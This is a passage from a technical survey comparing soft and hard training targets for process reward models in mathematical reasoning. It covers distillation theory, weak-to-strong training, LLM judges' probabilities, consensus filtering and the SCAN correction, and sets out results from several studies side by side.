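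Even a perfect proxy therefore produces a miscalibrated student when its estimates are thresholded into hard labels, and more data cannot fix this. Simulations with 200 labeled and 800 unlabeled examples agreed with the calculation. The hard-label student's error grew as the probability of the second event approached one half, where thresholding changes the estimate most. The stochastic labels were also binary but did not cause this error, so it came from the threshold, as with rollouts.

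Another part of their theory explains which proxy errors the student inherits. For squared error and losses such as cross-entropy, the bound depends on the proxy's error after averaging over the helper information. If the proxy is too high on one step and too low on another, the errors cancel as long as the student cannot tell the two steps apart. But the student does inherit the error if the proxy is too low on every valid step in hard problems.

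Better calibration did not always improve accuracy. Xia and Wainwright predicted which of 709 heart-attack patients would return with a cardiovascular emergency within six months, using drug prescriptions as the helper information. They hid most of the labels, repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each labeled fraction, and found slightly higher test accuracy with hard labels than with stochastic soft ones. Part of the difference may come from drawing the soft labels at random, which adds noise that training on the probabilities themselves would avoid. Xia and Wainwright also say that a miscalibrated classifier can be more accurate than a calibrated one.

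### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same architecture, so the teacher has no extra capacity to pass on. It can still help when the labels are noisy. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, train the student on the weighted loss

$$\xi\,\ell(\text{teacher's prediction}) + (1-\xi)\,\ell(\text{given label}).$$

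In linear regression, raising $\xi$ from 0 to 1 lowers the variance due to label noise and raises the bias. With enough noise, the best $\xi$ is above 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight and pushes the student away from them. Values above 1 also worked best on several image datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. Training students only on the teacher's predictions gave no benefit when the labels were clean and a larger benefit as the noise increased.

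Their result for two classes shows how thresholding the teacher's probabilities can discard information the student needs to correct flipped labels. They assume that examples of the same class resemble each other equally, that the classes share no features, and that a random fraction of the labels is flipped. For one setting of the regularization, they prove that when this fraction is between 37.5% and 46.1%, the teacher repeats every flipped label while the student gets every example right. The teacher's probabilities for mislabeled examples are on the wrong side of one half, but the correctly labeled majority of their class has moved them closer to it, and a second round of training moves them to the correct side.

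Converting the teacher's predictions to hard labels before training the student removes the whole benefit. In this range, the teacher's hard predictions on the training set are the same as the corrupted labels, so the student learns exactly what the teacher learned. The proof also requires errors to be random within each class. If a labeling model mislabels nearly all valid steps in a certain kind of problem, there is no correctly labeled majority to pull the predictions toward the correct label.

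Softer targets are not always better. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) reports that the best teacher for a student gave more extreme probabilities than the best model trained without distillation. In image recognition, *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) describes hard labels as the dominant choice when a model labels new images for further training, because they widen the margin between classes. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), which presents one of the best-known systems of this kind, reports that both hard and soft labels worked, but soft labels did slightly better on images unlike the original training data.

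### Hardened labels in weak-to-strong training

What if the student is more capable than its teacher? *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study from OpenAI, trained large models on labels from small ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

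Students nearly always beat their teachers, but they typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to train a reward model on human preferences between chatbot answers. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. According to the study, with plain training on unlimited data labeled by the teacher, the student should imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

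To counter this, the study added a confidence loss. It hardens the student's own prediction at a threshold and trains on the result alongside the teacher's label. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ the weak label and $\hat f_t$ the hardened prediction. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, giving the two terms weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ is the same as training on the single target

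$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f_t.$$

If the teacher gives a step 0.3, the student gives it 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the confidence loss rounds the student's score to 1 and the target is 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the student can still classify the step as correct. If the student had given it 0.2, the score would round to 0 and the target would be 0.15. On 22 language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

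The method hardens the student's own predictions and leaves the teacher's labels as soft as they were, so its success is not evidence for hard labels. It can only help when the student's predictions are more accurate than the teacher's.

Later studies found smaller effects. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the confidence loss slightly improved GPT-2 models on a harmlessness task, with a weight of $\alpha=0.2$, kept low because the batches were small. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) trained a commercial model whose loss could not be changed, so it imitated the method by adding the strong model's own answers to the training data. Accuracy rose, but the strong model learned less of the style the weak model was supposed to teach.

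*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports a consistent gain from reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of prediction and target. For two classes, with score $r$ and target $y$, it is

$$-\big[\,r\log y + (1-r)\log(1-y)\,\big].$$

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in $r$, so for a single target it is lowest at $r=1$ if the target is above one half and at $r=0$ if it is below. The loss therefore pushes the student toward the binary verdict, with a gradient proportional to the logit of the target, which is zero when the target is 0.5. This gives uncertain labels the weak influence that Ma and colleagues expected from ordinary cross-entropy, but the student no longer learns to match the target probability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines the two losses according to how confident the teacher is.

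### A judge's probability and its verdict

A model judge that answers YES or NO about a step assigns a probability to each answer, and one that gives a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most likely score can reduce different probability distributions to the same number. If a judge puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, its most likely score is 4 and its mean score is 4.4. If it puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 1, the most likely score is still 4, but the mean is 2.8.

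*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of a judge's output distribution with its most likely output. Four language models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections with known human preferences. The judges scored the answers separately, scored them together or named the better one, with and without writing out their reasoning first. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers separately and without reasoning, the mean raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

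Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores were equal for 35% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the better answer 69% of the time. Replacing 0.5 with 0.69 on 35% of the pairs adds about 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points gained. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of 4.0 points.

Other studies found similar results. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sampled five scores from each judge and found that their average agreed better with human ratings than the score from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In one set of four comparisons, the correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.03. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that soft scoring usually beats hard decoding, though the best score range varied by judge and dataset. They then combined the score distributions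 of several judges, using weights that depend on the example. Across 16 combinations of task and judges, this raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the strongest single judge, and 12 of the 16 improved.

These experiments use the judge's output directly. A reward model trained on that output gives graded scores even if all its labels are 0 or 1, so most of the ties between verdicts disappear. Hardening the judge's probabilities into verdicts still biases the scores, however. Suppose a calibrated judge gives 0.6 to every step in one group of steps that look alike to the reward model, and in another such group gives 0.95 to half of the steps and 0.45 to the rest. A reward model trained on the probabilities scores the groups at 0.6 and 0.7, the true shares of valid steps, while one trained on the verdicts scores them at 1 and 0.5, which is the wrong order. How often this happens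 in practice is an open question. Wang and colleagues note that two earlier projects trained students on judges' probabilities but did not compare them with students trained on written judgments. The tests by Wang and colleagues involve no training.

The judge's probability must also reflect some uncertainty, and written reasoning removes much of it. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately on a scale from 0 to 1, its score distributions had an average standard deviation of 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without it. After reasoning, the score follows from one line of argument, so the mean and the most likely score are nearly the same. For Llama, leaving out the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean score from 72.7% to 79.3%. But a judge may need reasoning to find the error in a difficult proof, and the smaller models did need it to choose the better of two answers. Having the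 judge evaluate the step several times and averaging its verdicts keeps both the reasoning and the uncertainty, but takes several times as much compute.

Preference labels can also be binary or probabilistic. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the label "answer A is better" with the probability that A is better, estimated from several people's votes or a model's scores. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that this probability can come from a judge's averaged verdicts, stated score or token probabilities. Both papers use it in preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers.

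The effect is easiest to see in an ordinary reward model for pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Cross-entropy with a soft label $q$ is then lowest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.85 for a label of 0.7, and at 2.94 for a label of 0.95. For a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the label can't be used to tell a narrow preference from an obvious one.

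### Belief about a step and frequency of success

The variance argument also applies to rollouts if the reward model is meant to predict success. The success probability $p$ then corresponds to the true label probability, and the outcome of one rollout corresponds to a hard label. Thresholding at one half introduces the same bias as it does for Xia and Wainwright's proxy.

The analogy fails if the target is step correctness. A better judge would move from 0.5 toward 0 or 1, but a share of 0.5 can already equal the true frequency of later success. In distillation theory, a good teacher's numbers are close to the probability of the label the student should learn. The success probability is for a different label, so its distance from the probability of correctness, $\eta$, counts as teacher bias.

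A judge estimates the right quantity, the probability that a step is valid, but it doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Menon and colleagues say a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect randomness in the label rather than the teacher's own limitations. The validity of a proof step isn't random, so the judge's uncertainty comes entirely from its limitations. Its probabilities are still good targets if, among steps the student cannot distinguish, their average matches the fraction that are valid. A judge that systematically misses certain kinds of error does not meet this condition.

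In the solution that treats 481 as prime, a judge that makes the same mistake might give the step a 0.97 probability of being correct. The soft target is then 0.97 and the hard target is 1, and the reward model learns the mistake from either. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the soft target to 0.85, but no temperature lowers it below 0.5, and the same softening applies to every step the judge is right about. A rollout from that step could expose the error by reaching a wrong final answer, or hide it if the labeling model factored 481 correctly anyway. Model judges and rollouts can therefore fail on different steps, which is why Zhang and colleagues' consensus filtering requires them to agree.

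## Direct comparisons of soft and hard targets in reward models

According to theories of label noise and distillation, either soft or hard targets could work better, depending on the data and how the scores are used. Six teams have trained reward models on both, all using the any-success rule to set the hard targets. Two found soft targets clearly better, and three found little or no difference. One found hard targets clearly better, but only after filtering its training data.

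A target's popularity is weak evidence that it works better, because teams sometimes choose targets for convenience. Like *Math-Shepherd*, *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems with images, uses the any-success rule because it fits the standard training loss for language models.

### Judging individual steps

*Math-Shepherd* compared the labels themselves before comparing reward models. On 160 steps checked by hand, the any-success labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to lucky successes. The soft labels got steadily closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. The paper concludes that soft labels could in theory be better than the 86% suggests.

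Part of this advantage comes from measuring closeness with cross-entropy. *Math-Shepherd* lists the accuracy and cross-entropy of four sets of binary labels, and the cross-entropy is always between 13.4 and 14.0 times the error rate. A wrong binary label therefore has a cross-entropy of about 13.7. A soft label's cross-entropy is that high only if the label is exactly 0 on a valid step or exactly 1 on a wrong one. The baker's second step is wrong but had 1 success in 8, so the cross-entropy is about 13.7 for its any-success label and only 0.13 for its soft label. More rollouts also make it rarer for a valid step to get a soft label of exactly 0, so the average cross-entropy falls even if many labels stay far from the truth.

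*Math-Shepherd* reports that PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well, but gives no figures. It suggests that the hard labels were already good enough.

*AURORA* (2025) also compares labels, but its labels come from a model judge that assesses each step under several prompts. Averaging the judge's outputs gave more accurate labels than a majority vote, which improved little on the single prompts. This agrees with the findings on judges in the previous section, but it doesn't settle whether soft or hard labels are better for rollouts, because the share of correct rollouts estimates a different quantity.

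Luo and colleagues found the largest advantage for soft targets in judging steps. They used 8 rollouts per step and cross-entropy for both targets. The PRM trained on soft targets classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, and the one trained on hard targets 63.3%. Another PRM learned from pairs of possible next steps and reached 64.2%. For two steps with success shares $p$ and $q$, its target was the chance that a rollout from the first step succeeds while one from the second fails, with ties split evenly:

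$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p-q).$$

The 70.1% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say who or what labeled the test steps. It says only that the team built a small test set from the test portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The result is evidence about step correctness if people labeled the steps, but if the labels came from rollouts, it shows only that soft targets are better for predicting rollouts.

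The paper also doesn't state the cutoff above which a step counted as correct. With a cutoff of 0.5 and 8 rollouts, an ideal model trained on soft targets accepts steps with a success probability above 0.5, while one trained on the any-success rule accepts steps with a probability above 0.083. This difference could account for some or all of the 6.8-point gap, and choosing a separate cutoff for each model might remove it.

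In their first trials, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team found almost no difference between soft and hard targets. They used 8 rollouts, from models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, and trained with squared error on the soft targets and cross-entropy on the hard ones. Both process reward models (PRMs) had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, and their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the four subsets. Both also rejected most of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. The PRM trained on hard targets accepted 28.0% of them, and the one trained on soft targets accepted 29.2%.

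The theory predicts near-identical results because the two targets rank steps in the same order and ProcessBench's separate cutoff for each model largely removes the effect of their different score spacing.

### Choosing among answers

The Qwen team trained one PRM on hard targets and another on soft targets. On Best-of-8, the hard-target PRM averaged 65.5% over seven benchmarks, and the soft-target PRM averaged 64.4%. The hard-target PRM was ahead on five benchmarks and tied on the other two. Neither PRM was as good as majority voting.

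*MM-PRM* found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Its policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that solves school mathematics problems that include images, also served as the labeling model. The team trained both PRMs with cross-entropy on about 747,000 step labels, then ran Best-of-16 on 500 test problems and combined the step scores in six ways. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

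| How step scores were combined | Soft target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Average | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Highest score | 43.4 | 35.6 |
| Sum of log probabilities | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Sum of log odds | 43.2 | 33.8 |
| Average odds | 42.8 | 37.0 |

Soft targets did better in all six rows, but the rows aren't independent because they all use the same two PRMs. With averaging, the PRM trained on hard targets was barely better than picking a solution at random, which would match the policy's own accuracy of 33.9% on these problems.

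The advantage is only 3 problems out of 500 when comparing solutions by their lowest step score, but 7.8 points when comparing them by their highest. The any-success rule loses nearly all the information at the high end of the scale, while the two targets carry similar information at the low end.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller differences between targets. Its reward model has two outputs. One learns step correctness from DeepSeek-V3's judgments, and the other learns the probability of success from 8 rollouts per step. The final score is the first output plus a weight times the second. Chen and colleagues used squared error to train the second output on soft targets, hard targets, or the final answer's label copied to every step.

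Soft targets outperformed hard ones in all eight comparisons (two base models, two benchmarks and two values of N), but only by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. They beat the copied answer labels by 0.9 points on average. The design probably shrinks the difference between soft and hard targets, because both versions use the other output to judge correctness. It also uses the rollout labels to predict success, which is the task soft targets suit best in theory.

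In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, a separate group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mostly found that hard targets performed slightly better than soft ones. They ran 16 rollouts per step, used cross-entropy for both targets and scored each solution by its lowest step score. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For their largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, they report that hard targets performed better in most cases, especially when N was large.

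Their detailed results for other settings depend on the benchmark. On MATH, hard targets won 13 of 15 comparisons, by 0.4 points on average. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, soft targets won 7 of 10 and tied once, by 0.1 points on average. Standard deviations between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 points, so most individual differences are within the noise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used the PRMs to train the policies. Each policy generated 16 solutions per question, the PRM picked the best, and the policy trained on those. The team reports that hard targets consistently did better, but its table shows this in only three of four cases. On MATH, hard targets led by about one point with both policies. On GSM8K, each type of target led with one policy, by half a point. The team notes that its finding conflicts with the result of Luo and colleagues.

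*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) uses a win rate estimated by sampling as a reward in reinforcement learning. Thresholding this rate at one half worked better than using it directly, with the rewards scaled to match. But no reward model is trained on the win rate, so the result is limited evidence about training targets.

### Targets between soft and hard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also propose a target that slides between the two. If $s$ is the share of successful rollouts, the target is

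$$y_\eta = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\!\big(1-s+s\,e^{\eta}\big).$$

This approaches the share as $\eta$ approaches 0, and approaches 1 for any share above 0 as $\eta$ grows, which is the any-success rule. A share of 1/8 becomes 0.29 at $\eta=2$ and 0.79 at $\eta=10$, while a share of 0 stays at 0.

The best setting was $\eta=1$ or 2 on MATH and $\eta=15$ on GSM8K, and results worsened toward either extreme. This suggests that the best target is softer for the harder MATH problems than for GSM8K. But in the direct comparison, hard targets did better on MATH and soft targets did better on GSM8K. Both findings can be true if accuracy peaks between the two extremes, but they don't provide a simple rule for choosing a target by difficulty. The best of seven settings will also tend to look better than the extremes partly by chance.

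Chen and colleagues did not find this advantage for the intermediate target. They trained a PRM with that target and a *Math-Shepherd* PRM on each of three base models, and the PRM with the intermediate target averaged 0.1 to 0.7 points lower.

### Consensus filtering

The Qwen team's experiments with consensus filtering provide the clearest result in favor of hard targets. In a first test, the rollout labels and the judge's labels matched on the first error in about 40% of 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on only the matching solutions did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three hardly differed on Best-of-8.

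The team then built a larger dataset of 3 million examples, filtered it to 1.5 million, and trained PRMs on soft and hard targets from both versions. Before filtering, the difference between the two kinds of PRM was small. Filtering improved both, but the PRMs trained on hard targets gained far more and ended up clearly ahead on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8. The team argues that noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

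However, the filter compares the judge's verdicts with the any-success labels, so it removes errors from those labels but leaves the shares unchanged. The table shows the mean targets for three steps with 8 rollouts, assuming that the judge is always right and that a solution is kept exactly when the judge's verdict on the step matches the label.

| Step | Success probability | Soft target, before → after | Any-success label, before → after |
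|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hard problem | 0.1 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.57 → 1 |
| Valid, medium problem | 0.5 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.996 → 1 |
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 0.1 | 0.10 → 0 | 0.57 → 0 |

Before filtering, neither target separates the valid step in the hard problem from the wrong one. After filtering, the any-success label separates them perfectly. The soft target also improves, because the wrong step now gets 0, but the valid step averages only 0.18, so a reward model trained on the soft target would still reject the valid step at a cutoff of 0.5.

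After filtering, the hard label of every remaining step up to the first error matches the judge's verdict, while the soft target still records only how often the labeling model succeeded. Hard targets may therefore have performed better because they now recorded step correctness, rather than because they were binary.

Results from Xie and colleagues support this reading. When a judge discounted rollouts that had corrected the step, the average F1 of their PRM on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3. The team then replaced a step's label with the PRM's own score whenever the two differed by more than a threshold, so a step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.8 got a target of 0.8. After three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average F1 was 57.4.

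The PRM became much better at finding errors even though many of the final targets were graded. Those grades were the PRM's estimates of correctness, not shares of successful rollouts. The gain doesn't show that graded targets are better than hard ones on cleaned data, because Xie and colleagues did not compare the replacement scores with the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, and each iteration added training.

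### Stricter thresholds

The Qwen team also varied the threshold for hard targets on the 3 million unfiltered examples. As they raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, results got worse on both Best-of-8 and ProcessBench. They recommend the any-success rule.

This finding qualifies their argument that targets should be binary because correctness is binary. On the same unfiltered data, soft targets did about as well as the any-success rule and stricter hard targets did worse, so soft targets probably also beat the stricter hard targets. The results for hard targets depended on where the team set the threshold, so using binary labels was not enough by itself.

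The sweep also seems to conflict with *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, which argues that positive labels based on very few successes act like flipped labels. Suppose that a step's clean label is 1 with probability $q$ and that noise flips a fraction $\eta$ of labels. The paper shows that for an ideally trained model the mean squared gradient is then proportional to

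$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta.$$

For $q=0.95$, flipping 10% of labels raises the expected squared difference between a binary label and $q$ from 0.048 to 0.129, so most of the total comes from label noise. This might suggest that a positive label should require more than one success.

But a stricter threshold keeps the doubtful steps in the data and relabels them as wrong, including those that are valid. If a valid step in a hard problem has a success probability of 0.1, the any-success rule mislabels it 43% of the time with 8 rollouts, and a rule that requires two successes mislabels it 81% of the time. Both findings can therefore be right, because discarding positive labels that rest on a single success may help, while turning them into negative labels may hurt. Consensus filtering discards such labels when they conflict with the judge's verdict.

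### The results side by side

The table covers all six teams. Every hard target in it uses the any-success rule. Scores are percentages except for ProcessBench, which uses F1.

| Study | Labeling model | Rollouts per step | Loss | Filtering | Test | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | LLemma, 7B | 8 | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-N | About equal | About equal |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini Pro or Gemma 2 | 8 | Cross-entropy | By problem difficulty | Accuracy on steps | 70.1 | 63.3 |
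| Qwen team | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 8 | Squared error (soft), cross-entropy (hard) | None | ProcessBench | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen team | Same | 8 | Same | None | Best-of-8, seven benchmarks | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen team | Qwen2.5-Math | 8 | Probably the same | Consensus | ProcessBench and Best-of-8 | Lower | Clearly higher |
| *MM-PRM* | Its own policy, 8B | Up to 1,000 per problem | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-16, average score | 43.0 | 34.4 |
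| *MM-PRM* | Same | Same | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-16, lowest score | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | 16 | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-64, GSM8K | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | 16 | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-64, MATH | 40.2 | 41.1 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 16 | Cross-entropy | None | Best-of-64, MATH, stronger policy | 68.3 | 68.8 |
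| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | 8 | Squared error | None | Best-of-512, MATH | 63.4 | 62.8 |

The Mistral rows are for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The *Math-Shepherd* entries are based on the assumption that its comparison used the paper's main training data.

### Why do the results disagree?

Results only partly support the idea that hard targets are better for finding errors and soft targets are better for picking right answers. The Qwen team's filtered results on ProcessBench fit this pattern, as do the Best-of-N results of *MM-PRM* and Chen and colleagues. The Qwen team's Best-of-8 results, where hard targets were ahead before and after filtering, don't fit it, and neither do the MATH results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues found that soft targets did better at judging steps, which also goes against the pattern unless their test labels came from rollouts.

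On PRMBench, a test of error detection, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on a judge's verdicts did better on early steps, while one trained to predict success did better on later steps. A plausible reason is that the labeling model has less room to repair a late error. The location of errors in a benchmark could change which kind of label looks better, even when every benchmark measures step correctness.

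Consensus filtering explains why the Qwen team's results changed, since it makes the hard labels more accurate but leaves many valid steps with soft targets well below 1. It can't explain why soft targets did better for Luo and colleagues and *MM-PRM*, because neither filtered with a judge. Luo and colleagues did remove questions that the model solved in all or none of 32 attempts. This narrower range of difficulty should help soft targets, because the share of successful attempts then depends less on the problem. The filtering explanation is also incomplete for Best-of-8, where targets that are too low for hard problems should do less harm than on ProcessBench.

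The Qwen team's use of two losses is a flaw in their design because squared error and cross-entropy can train at different speeds, even though they have the same ideal score. For example, suppose a model computes its score from a logit and gives 0.99 to a step with a target of 0. The gradient on the logit is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 0.02 for squared error, so a PRM trained with squared error would correct such mistakes more slowly.

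However, soft and hard targets tied on ProcessBench before filtering with the same two losses. If the team kept those losses for the filtered data, they alone cannot explain the large gap that appeared. Other teams used cross-entropy for both targets and still disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mostly found hard targets ahead on MATH, while *MM-PRM* found soft targets far ahead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained PRMs by regression and got clearly worse results on MATH for every target, but they also changed the format of the training examples, so the loss may not be the cause.

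The Qwen team also attributes the weakness of soft targets to the small number of rollouts, since 8 rollouts give only a rough estimate. But Luo and colleagues also used 8, as did Chen and colleagues, and both groups found that soft targets did better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 16 and mostly found that hard targets did better. Filtering also turned a small difference between soft and hard targets into a large one without changing the number of rollouts.

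The strength of the labeling model doesn't predict the results any better. Soft targets did not help the Qwen team most, although in theory the any-success rule loses the most information when the labeling model usually succeeds. Hard targets did not do well in *MM-PRM*, whose labeling model solved about a third of the test problems, even though the rule should protect valid steps from a weak model's failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared labeling models that solved 28.6% and 42.8% of MATH problems, and hard targets led by about one point after policy training with both.

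How testers combine step scores accounts for some of the results that the other explanations miss. *Math-Shepherd* and Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score and found little difference between soft and hard targets, as did *MM-PRM* with the same rule. But the Qwen team multiplied the step scores and found hard targets slightly ahead, while *MM-PRM* found soft targets 6 points ahead when it summed log probabilities, which ranks solutions the same way as multiplying. The combination rule also can't explain results from tests of single steps, which don't combine scores.

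Multiple-choice questions may also have hurt the hard targets in *MM-PRM*. They make up half of the 10,000 problems behind its training data, and a rollout can answer them correctly by guessing. With four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 8 attempts 90% of the time. The any-success rule would then label most wrong steps in these problems as correct, while their soft targets would average 0.25. This could explain why the PRM trained on hard targets was so little better than chance, but the explanation is speculative because the paper doesn't report results by question type.

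Chance also affects these comparisons. Among the smaller differences, only those reported by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang, Wang and colleagues were measured with several random seeds. With 500 test problems and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error of a single result is about 2.2 points, although comparing two PRMs on the same candidate solutions reduces the error of their difference. Chance could more easily explain the Qwen team's 1.1-point lead on Best-of-8 than the 8.6-point difference in *MM-PRM*.

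### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations on one set of solutions with 32 rollouts per step. They could compute soft targets, any-success labels and stricter hard targets from the same rollouts, and use subsets of the rollouts to simulate smaller budgets. To isolate the effect of the loss, they could train every version once with cross-entropy and once with squared error. They could also label the same steps with a weaker model to measure the effect of the labeling model's strength. Running rollouts takes the most compute, but only the comparison with the weaker model would need new ones.

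Researchers should test each PRM on both error detection and Best-of-N. For error detection, they would need human labels and a separate cutoff for each PRM, chosen on held-out problems. For Best-of-N, they should report results using the lowest, last and average step scores. If soft targets still beat hard ones on human-labeled steps with these cutoffs, the spacing of the scores would not fully explain the result of Luo and colleagues.

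Shuffling the soft targets among the valid steps in the filtered data could show why hard targets worked better than soft targets after filtering. This would keep the same values below 1 but break their connection to difficulty. If a PRM trained on the shuffled targets found errors as well as one trained on hard targets, the connection to difficulty would be the problem. If it did as badly as one trained on the original soft targets, the spread of values below 1 would be enough to explain the worse error detection.

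Another version would replace the success shares in the filtered data with the judge's probabilities that each step is valid. These probabilities are also soft targets, but they estimate whether a step is correct. If they matched or beat the hard targets, the Qwen team's result would be evidence against using success probabilities as labels for step correctness, not against soft targets in general. A control trained on a random half of the unfiltered data would show how much of the change came from the smaller dataset.

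The simplest check for *MM-PRM* would be to train and test on the fill-in-the-blank problems alone. If the advantage of soft targets shrank to the size that Chen and colleagues found, guessing would probably explain the difference between the two results.

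## Targets that correct for the labeling model's ability

All the targets in those comparisons depended on the labeling model's ability. Several methods keep the rollouts but change the target to reduce this dependence. (Park and colleagues instead leave the target alone and recalibrate a finished reward model to a given policy.)

A good correction would raise the target for a valid step in a hard problem and lower it for a wrong step that a strong model repairs. In the invented cases from earlier, the success probability is 0.1 both before and after the valid step. The wrong step, set here in an easy problem, lowers the success probability only from 0.95 to 0.9. Soft targets and any-success labels both score the wrong step higher than the valid one.

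### Dividing by the success rate on the problem

Ding and colleagues showed that rollout labels put errors too early on problems the labeling model seldom solves. They also found that when the any-success rule marked no error in a solution, it was wrong much less often if the model solved the problem in at least 75% of its attempts. When the rule did mark an error on these problems, the marked step was usually close to the true one, and it was too late more often than too early.

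Their method, SCAN, builds on these observations. The team estimated the model's success rate on each of 7,500 competition problems from 64 or 128 sampled solutions. It added solutions with a wrong answer to the training data only if this rate was above a threshold, and ran 8 rollouts from each step in order until it reached a step from which none succeeded. If the model usually solved the problem, the team added solutions with the right answer and labeled every step correct. It ran no rollouts for these solutions, since a ten-step solution would need 80.

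Write $s$ for the success rate on the problem, $c_t$ for the share of successful rollouts after step $t$, and $t_0$ for the first step with no successes. The target is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t/s,\;1) & \text{if } t_0 - t \le d,\\ \mathbb{1}[c_t > 0] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The target is therefore soft for the last $d$ steps before $t_0$ and follows the any-success rule for earlier steps. Because rollouts tend to locate errors slightly late, the steps just before $t_0$ are the most likely to be wrong even though a few rollouts from them succeed. Earlier steps are more likely to be valid, and labeling them 1 keeps the labeling model's later mistakes from lowering their targets.

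Suppose the labeling model solves the baker's problem in 80% of its attempts. With $d=2$, all three steps fall in the soft range, and their targets are 0.94, 0.16 and 0. The any-success rule gave 1, 1 and 0, so SCAN lowers the target for the wrong subtraction from 1 to 0.16.

Dividing by $s$ is meant to cancel the labeling model's ability. For example, a weak model might solve a problem 50% of the time from the start and 25% of the time from a given step, while a strong model might solve it 90% and 45% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.5 for both models.

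The two ratios agree because ability multiplies both of a model's success rates by the same factor. Ratios can differ between models when the models repair wrong steps. The strong model from the earlier example succeeds from valid steps 95% of the time and repairs a wrong one 30% of the time, while the weak model's rates are 50% and 2%. If each model solves the whole problem as often as it succeeds from valid steps, both get a ratio of 1 for a valid step. For the wrong step, the strong model's ratio is 0.32 and the weak model's is 0.04.

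Since $s$ is never above 1, dividing by it can't lower a target. For the wrong step that the strong model repairs 90% of the time, the target rises from 0.9 to 0.95, which is barely better than the any-success label. SCAN helps more with errors the model seldom repairs. If the model repaired the step only 10% of the time, the target would average 0.11, versus 0.57 for the any-success label.

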